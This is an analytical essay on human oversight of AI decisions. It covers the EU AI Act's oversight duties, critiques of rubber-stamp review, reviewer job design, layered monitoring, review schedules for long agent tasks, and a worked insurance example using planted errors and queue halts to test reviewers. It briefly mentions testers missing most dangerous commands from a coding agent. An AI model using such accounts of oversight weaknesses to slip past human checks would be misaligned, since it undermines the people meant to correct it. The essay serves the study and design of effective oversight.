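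Providers could close this gap themselves. Deployers must follow a provider's instructions, so the provider could use them to limit how many decisions a reviewer handles in an hour. Providers would have little commercial reason to set such a limit, since it would make their products more expensive to run.

The clause on automation bias is also weak. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming this bias in legislation. A provider might try to satisfy the clause with an on-screen warning, but knowing about the bias doesn't remove it. The doctors who classified heart sounds needed to know that the AI had become less accurate, and they would not have learned that from a general warning about over-reliance.

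An override button has a similar limitation, because the employer decides what happens to people who press it. If a European employer threatened to dismiss reviewers for departing from a forecast, as naviHealth reportedly did, it would arguably deny them the authority that Article 26 requires.

The strictest rule covers software that identifies people at a distance, for instance from camera footage. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have confirmed it separately. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, border control, migration and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Separate confirmation is better than letting the second person see the first one's answer, but both people would still start from the software's match.

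None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. The new date is 2 December 2027 for what the National Law Review calls stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could therefore start selling a hiring system to private employers in November 2027 and never have to meet Article 14, provided it did not significantly change the design.

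### When a reviewer makes a bad system acceptable

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect. Green also found that the policies help governments adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because the promise of oversight reassures the public without fixing them.

Suppose a city wants software that flags benefit claimants for fraud, and critics point out that it often accuses innocent people. The city promises that a caseworker will check every accusation, the objections lose force, and the city buys the software. If the caseworker can't tell which accusations are false, claimants are no safer, but the city and the vendor can now blame the caseworker. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) cites Elish's term for someone in this position,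 a "moral crumple zone". The person takes the blame and protects the machine, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

One reply is that people sometimes oversee algorithms well. Green acknowledges the evidence from Allegheny County, where screeners noticed many scores that were too low. Sweden's radiologists were also mostly right when they overruled the AI's highest warnings. But Anthropic's testers blocked fewer than one dangerous command in seven. These results are too varied to support a general claim that people can't oversee algorithms. Green's second point still holds, because a government that hasn't tested the oversight it promises doesn't know which of these groups its own reviewers will resemble.

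Another reply is that better screens, training and working conditions could make oversight effective. Green thinks such improvements have limits. For example, a reviewer of individual accusations can't correct a decision to collect the wrong data or settle whether the city should use such software. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on the AI Act, falls between these views. It defends human oversight as a necessary safeguard but criticises the Act's assumptions about human judgment, what reviewers can know and who is responsible.

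Green proposes that government agencies justify both an algorithm and its proposed oversight before adopting them, with empirical evidence that the oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could proceed only if the public approved. Officials could rubber-stamp a justification as a caseworker rubber-stamps an accusation, but they would have weeks or months for one decision, whereas a caseworker may make hundreds in a day. They could also ask for a trial with known errors before agreeing. Green's proposal covers only governments, so a private insurer would need some other body to approve its plans.

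### Reviewing as a job

Psychologists who study work design look at what people do in their jobs, how much say they have in it and how it affects them. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues applied this approach to reviewers in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025). They ran workshops with four groups of three people from psychology and computer science. Each participant had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 answers to university exercises, or less than 15 seconds per answer. The groups then discussed what had helped or annoyed them, and in a later session they designed a better screen on paper.

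Participants often tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about looking for undeserved points where they knew the AI was weak, or making sure borderline answers got fair marks. Some focused on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which is risky because the AI's mistakes may be in the tedious ones.

In the discussions, participants wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its marks, a meaningful part in the work, and contact with other reviewers and with the AI. Faas and colleagues combined these needs with the SMART model, an existing theory of work design, to produce twelve considerations for designing a reviewer's screen. They did not test whether the paper designs would help people catch more errors, and a 20-minute exercise can't show how reviewers would feel after a year.

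*SMART Work Design and Modern Sociotechnical Theory* (Oeij, Dhondt and Vaas, 2025) explains the five job qualities that SMART stands for. For someone who checks AI-marked exams, these qualities might mean the following.

| Quality | What it could mean for the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Stimulating | Deciding difficult answers as well as confirming obvious ones |
| Mastery | Learning afterwards which corrections were right |
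| Agency | Choosing which answers to examine closely, and in what order |
| Relational | Discussing borderline answers with colleagues, and knowing how the marks affect students |
| Tolerable | Having a number of answers that one can check properly in the time |

Parker and Knight, who proposed the model, tested it statistically and found that these qualities were related to job satisfaction. That doesn't show that more satisfied reviewers find more mistakes. In the confectionery factory, self-governing groups enjoyed their work more without clearly doing it better. Faas and colleagues have reason to expect some benefit, since a reviewer who finds the job pointless may stop trying, but their study doesn't establish one.

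Oeij and colleagues object that SMART has no rules for designing the production process that creates the jobs. They think work psychologists too often adapt people to technology somebody else has already chosen. For example, a better screen might make checking 82 answers in 20 minutes less unpleasant, but the reviewer would still have less than 15 seconds for each.

The model can still be useful if designers apply it early. Oeij and colleagues describe how crew members and the people buying the technology used SMART to review the jobs planned for a future military submarine. They found roles that would waste people's skills and others that would tire them with long periods of passive monitoring. The planners changed the staffing and reconsidered the submarine's layout and technical specifications before it was built, though nobody yet knows whether the revised crew will perform better.

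### Who else should be watching

A reviewer who sees one output at a time may miss a problem that would be obvious across a thousand. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into three layers. In real-time oversight, a radiologist using an AI that checks brain scans for bleeding corrects the report on a particular patient. In systemic oversight, developers watch results across many patients and retrain the system if it gets worse. In the third layer, a compliance officer checks that the hospital and its supplier are meeting their legal and contractual obligations.

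They also distinguish three goals for reviewers: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and, most ambitiously, doing better together with the AI than either would alone. A hospital should decide which of these it expects, because they require different conditions. A doctor needs an up-to-date understanding of the patient to take over, but improving on a good AI also requires knowing when to accept its answer.

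The framework came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from several disciplines. Gaube and colleagues turned it into a template and filled it in for different fields. This shows that the template can describe real systems, but they did not compare organisations that used it with organisations that didn't. Extra layers of oversight could also make each group assume that another is watching, much as shifts on the conventional longwall left problems for the next shift.

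The layers need a way to exchange what they learn. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, studied this in predictive maintenance, where software forecasts when a machine will need repair. Specialists interpret the forecasts together, change their working procedures and refine the rules used to improve the system. For example, the software might warn that a pump is about to fail. An operator remembers that the pump was moving an unusually thick liquid that day, a mechanic opens it and finds nothing wrong, and a data specialist changes the rule that caused the false alarm. A lone reviewer could have dismissed the warning but would probably have seen it again the next time the pump moved thick liquid.

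Herrmann derived ten ways of organising such work from two case studies and presents them as variations, without claiming that any is best. The case studies do not measure how much joint interpretation reduces breakdowns. The electronics factory is better evidence that this kind of learning works, because operators with more control over faults began to prevent them. In both settings, people can inspect the machine and soon find out whether they were right. A team discussing a refused loan often can't find out, because nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

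### Friction, rotation and practice without AI

Users of AI agents have much less support than these specialists. Mitchell and colleagues complain that the burden of oversight "falls almost entirely on users", and that companies tell users to double-check the results without giving them adequate means to do so. They want developers to add friction at important moments and design screens that help users understand what the agent has been doing. Employers, for their part, should teach people to recognise fatigue, rotate them between tasks and preserve their skills.

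Their position paper argues for these measures without testing them. Friction means deliberately making a step slower or more demanding, such as by having a user type the recipient's name before an agent sends money. Evidence from other settings is mixed. Making people decide before they saw an AI's advice reduced over-reliance in the experiment on healthier meals but gave no protection in the one on heart sounds. Friction would also have to be rare, like the fuller permission prompts for coding agents.

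Rotation is standard in airports, but the four-month trial found no loss when screeners could work past 20 minutes and stop when they chose. This supports letting tired reviewers switch tasks more than it supports a fixed timetable. Training people to recognise fatigue fits well with that freedom, but it would do little for a reviewer who notices they are tired and still has to finish the queue within the hour.

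Regular practice without AI follows Bainbridge's advice to operators. However, clients or patients seen on practice days don't benefit from the AI, and the practice may not be enough if the Polish colonoscopy result is real. Practice on old cases with known answers would avoid experimenting on patients and would also let reviewers see how well they were doing.

### When to look during a long task

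An agent that writes a long report can make a wrong assumption in the first section and base everything else on it. Reviewing every section would take too long, so Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, study where a limited number of reviews would help most. They conclude that the gaps between reviews should stay the same or get longer as the work goes on.

The reasoning assumes that the agent drifts further from what the person wants the longer it works alone, and that each review takes longer than the one before because there is more to read. Suppose an agent writes twelve sections and a person reads the whole draft three times, the last time when it is complete. Each review removes the same share of the error. If the expected error is 1 unit in the first section after a review, 2 in the second, and so on, then three sections between reviews add 1 + 2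 + 3 = 6 units of error, four add 10 and five add 15.

| Reviews after sections | Error before correction | Sections read in total |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 7 and 12 | 6 + 10 + 15 = 31 | 22 |
| 4, 8 and 12 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 24 |
| 5, 9 and 12 | 15 + 10 + 6 = 31 | 26 |

The early schedule in the top row leaves as much error as the late one in the bottom row and saves the reviewer four sections of reading. Even spacing leaves slightly less error than either but takes two more sections of reading than the early schedule. Whether the reduction in error justifies the extra reading depends on how valuable the reviewer's time is. If the reviewer read only new sections, all three schedules would require twelve sections of reading and even spacing would be best. The case for early reviews in this example therefore depends on the extra reading that comes from rereading old sections.

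Luo and Ding report that experiments on writing literature reviews and building web pages support the principle. Their proof assumes that the agent's error depends only on how long it has worked since the last review, so in the proof a hurried review near the end counts as much as a careful one near the start. The principle also minimises total error and cost, which isn't the right aim if one late step could do serious damage. For example, an agent that pays an invoice in its eleventh step needs a check before that step, even if the schedule doesn't put one there.

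What the person can do at each review matters too. Chiodo and colleagues give the example of software that plans a car journey. It might propose one route for the driver to accept or reject, offer several to choose from at the end, or involve the driver throughout, from deciding where and when to travel to choosing the number of stops. Answering questions along the way can be far easier than choosing at the end. Twenty yes-or-no answers can narrow the options as much as picking one route from a list of 2²⁰ (more than a million).

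Chiodo and colleagues expect a person who can only say yes or stop to be particularly prone to automation bias, fatigue and lack of courage. Involving the person more makes it easier to explain how the system arrived at a result but harder to establish who was responsible for it. They criticise Article 14 for taking too simple a view of these differences. Their classification comes from the mathematical theory of computation, and they do not test how people perform under each arrangement.

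### Three reviewers and 600 items

This invented example compares ways of redesigning an overloaded review job. An insurer's AI proposes whether to pay or refuse 600 items a day from home-insurance claims, such as a damaged roof or a hotel bill. Three reviewers have six hours each to check them, a total of 18 hours, or 1.8 minutes per item. If a careful review takes 9 minutes, they can carefully review 120 items a day, and reviewing all 600 would take 90 hours.

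The table compares the present arrangement with five alternatives, on the assumption that 30 of the 600 proposals are wrong and that reviewers catch 80% of errors when careful and 30% when rushed.

| Arrangement | Reviewer hours per day | Items decided | Items read carefully | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush through everything | 18 | 600 | 0 | 9 | 21 |
| Slow the system to 120 items | 18 | 120 | 120 | 5 | 1 |
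| Hire 12 more reviewers | 90 | 600 | 600 | 24 | 6 |
| Review by risk, with a random sample | 18 | 600 | 120 | 15 | 15 |
| Group items into whole claims | 18 | 600 | 240 | 10 | 20 |
| Group items, slow to 400 and hire two | 30 | 400 | 400 | 16 | 4 |

Slowing the system makes careful review possible immediately, but 480 items a day have to wait or go to staff who decide them without AI. The review team's error figures would look excellent, but they would not include the harm caused by waiting, such as a family living longer with a leaking roof.

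Hiring more reviewers lets the insurer have every item read carefully without delays, but it takes five times as much reviewer time. If the number of items grew by 30% a year, the insurer would need 20 reviewers instead of 15 within a year. The new reviewers would also tend to miss the same things as the existing ones, particularly if they had the same training and saw the same persuasive explanation from the AI.

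For review by risk, suppose that reviewers read the 90 items with the highest risk scores, plus 30 chosen at random from the other 510. If 18 of the 30 errors are among the 90, the expected number caught is

18 × 0.8 + 12 × (30 / 510) × 0.8 ≈ 15

This takes no more of reviewers' time and catches more errors than rushing, as long as rushed reviewers catch fewer than half of them. But 480 items go out unread, which would break a promise that a person reviews every refusal. Reviewers will also miss any error that the risk score rates as safe.

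The random sample catches only about one error every two days, but its purpose is to estimate how many errors the risk score misses. Over 20 working days, reviewers would read 600 low-risk items and find about 11 errors. Since they catch 80%, the true number in those 600 is probably about 14, which suggests roughly 12 errors a day among all 510 low-risk items. An estimate from 11 errors is typically off by about 30%. If the number of hidden errors doubled, the insurer would probably notice after a month but might not after a week.

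Grouping saves time if reviewers spend much of it on background. Suppose that six of the nine minutes go on learning the customer's circumstances and policy, and three on the item itself. A claim with four items then takes

6 + 4 × 3 = 18 minutes

instead of 36, and the team can read 60 claims, or 240 items, a day. The reviewer can also spot contradictions, such as paying for a stained ceiling while refusing the leak that caused it. But an item may have to wait until the rest of the claim is ready, and a reviewer who misreads the policy can get all four items wrong. The blind spot is a fault that affects one item in each of many claims, because each reviewer may see it only once or twice. On its own, grouping catches barely more errors than rushing, since 360 items still go out unread.

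The last row is an example of joint optimisation. The insurer groups the items, limits the system to 100 claims a day and adds two reviewers. Reviewing the 100 claims takes 1,800 minutes, exactly the time five people have, and someone reads every item carefully. The insurer pays two more salaries, and the AI no longer handles 200 items a day. The reviewers have no spare time, so a day of unusually complicated claims would leave a backlog.

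### How the insurer would find out that review was failing

These results all depend on the assumption that careful reviewers catch 80% of errors. The insurer should test this, and under the last arrangement it could do so by planting five claims a day, each with one known error. Reviewing them would take 90 minutes, so the limit on real claims would have to drop from 100 to 95.

After four weeks the team would have seen 100 planted errors. If the true catch rate is 80%, the typical sampling error is about 4 percentage points for the whole team but 9 for a reviewer who has seen 20 of them. The results would therefore be a much better measure of the arrangement than of any one reviewer. A collapse would show up sooner, because if the catch rate fell to 30%, reviewers would find about 8 of the first week's 25 planted errors instead of 20. As at airports, the score would also need to be paired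 with a count of false alarms, which here are correct proposals that reviewers reject.

If the insurer uses a risk score to choose which claims people review, it should plant the errors before the claims are scored. Otherwise it would learn whether reviewers catch the errors they see, but not whether the score sends errors to them. If the score let a planted claim through, staff would have to withdraw it before it was paid. Planted errors also cover only the mistakes somebody has thought of, so the insurer would still need to check a random sample of claims. A second reviewer who can't see the first one's decision could do this.

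Giving reviewers the power to halt the queue would reveal a different kind of failure, the overload that they hide by rushing. When they rush, the queue is empty every evening, and a manager who looks only at the queue will think the team is coping. Suppose instead that reviewers take the time they need and may stop new items from arriving once the backlog exceeds a day's work, or 120 items. If 100 items arrive every hour and reviewers finish 20, the backlog would pass that limit after an hour and a half. The managers who decided how much the AI should produce would then have to deal with the overload.

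Reviewers could also halt the queue when the same fault appears in several claims, and return those claims to the people who run the AI. Chiodo and colleagues point out that someone correcting a machine's work must be as capable of the task as the machine, whereas stopping it may require only recognising an error. Each halt would delay honest claims, so the insurer would need a quick way to investigate and restart.

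A month without halts could mean that nothing went wrong or that reviewers were afraid to stop the queue. Managers could find out which by planting the same fault in several claims on one morning. If reviewers caught it every time but nobody halted the queue, the catch rate would look perfect. But the insurer would learn that its reviewers could see a fault in the system and didn't feel free to stop it.
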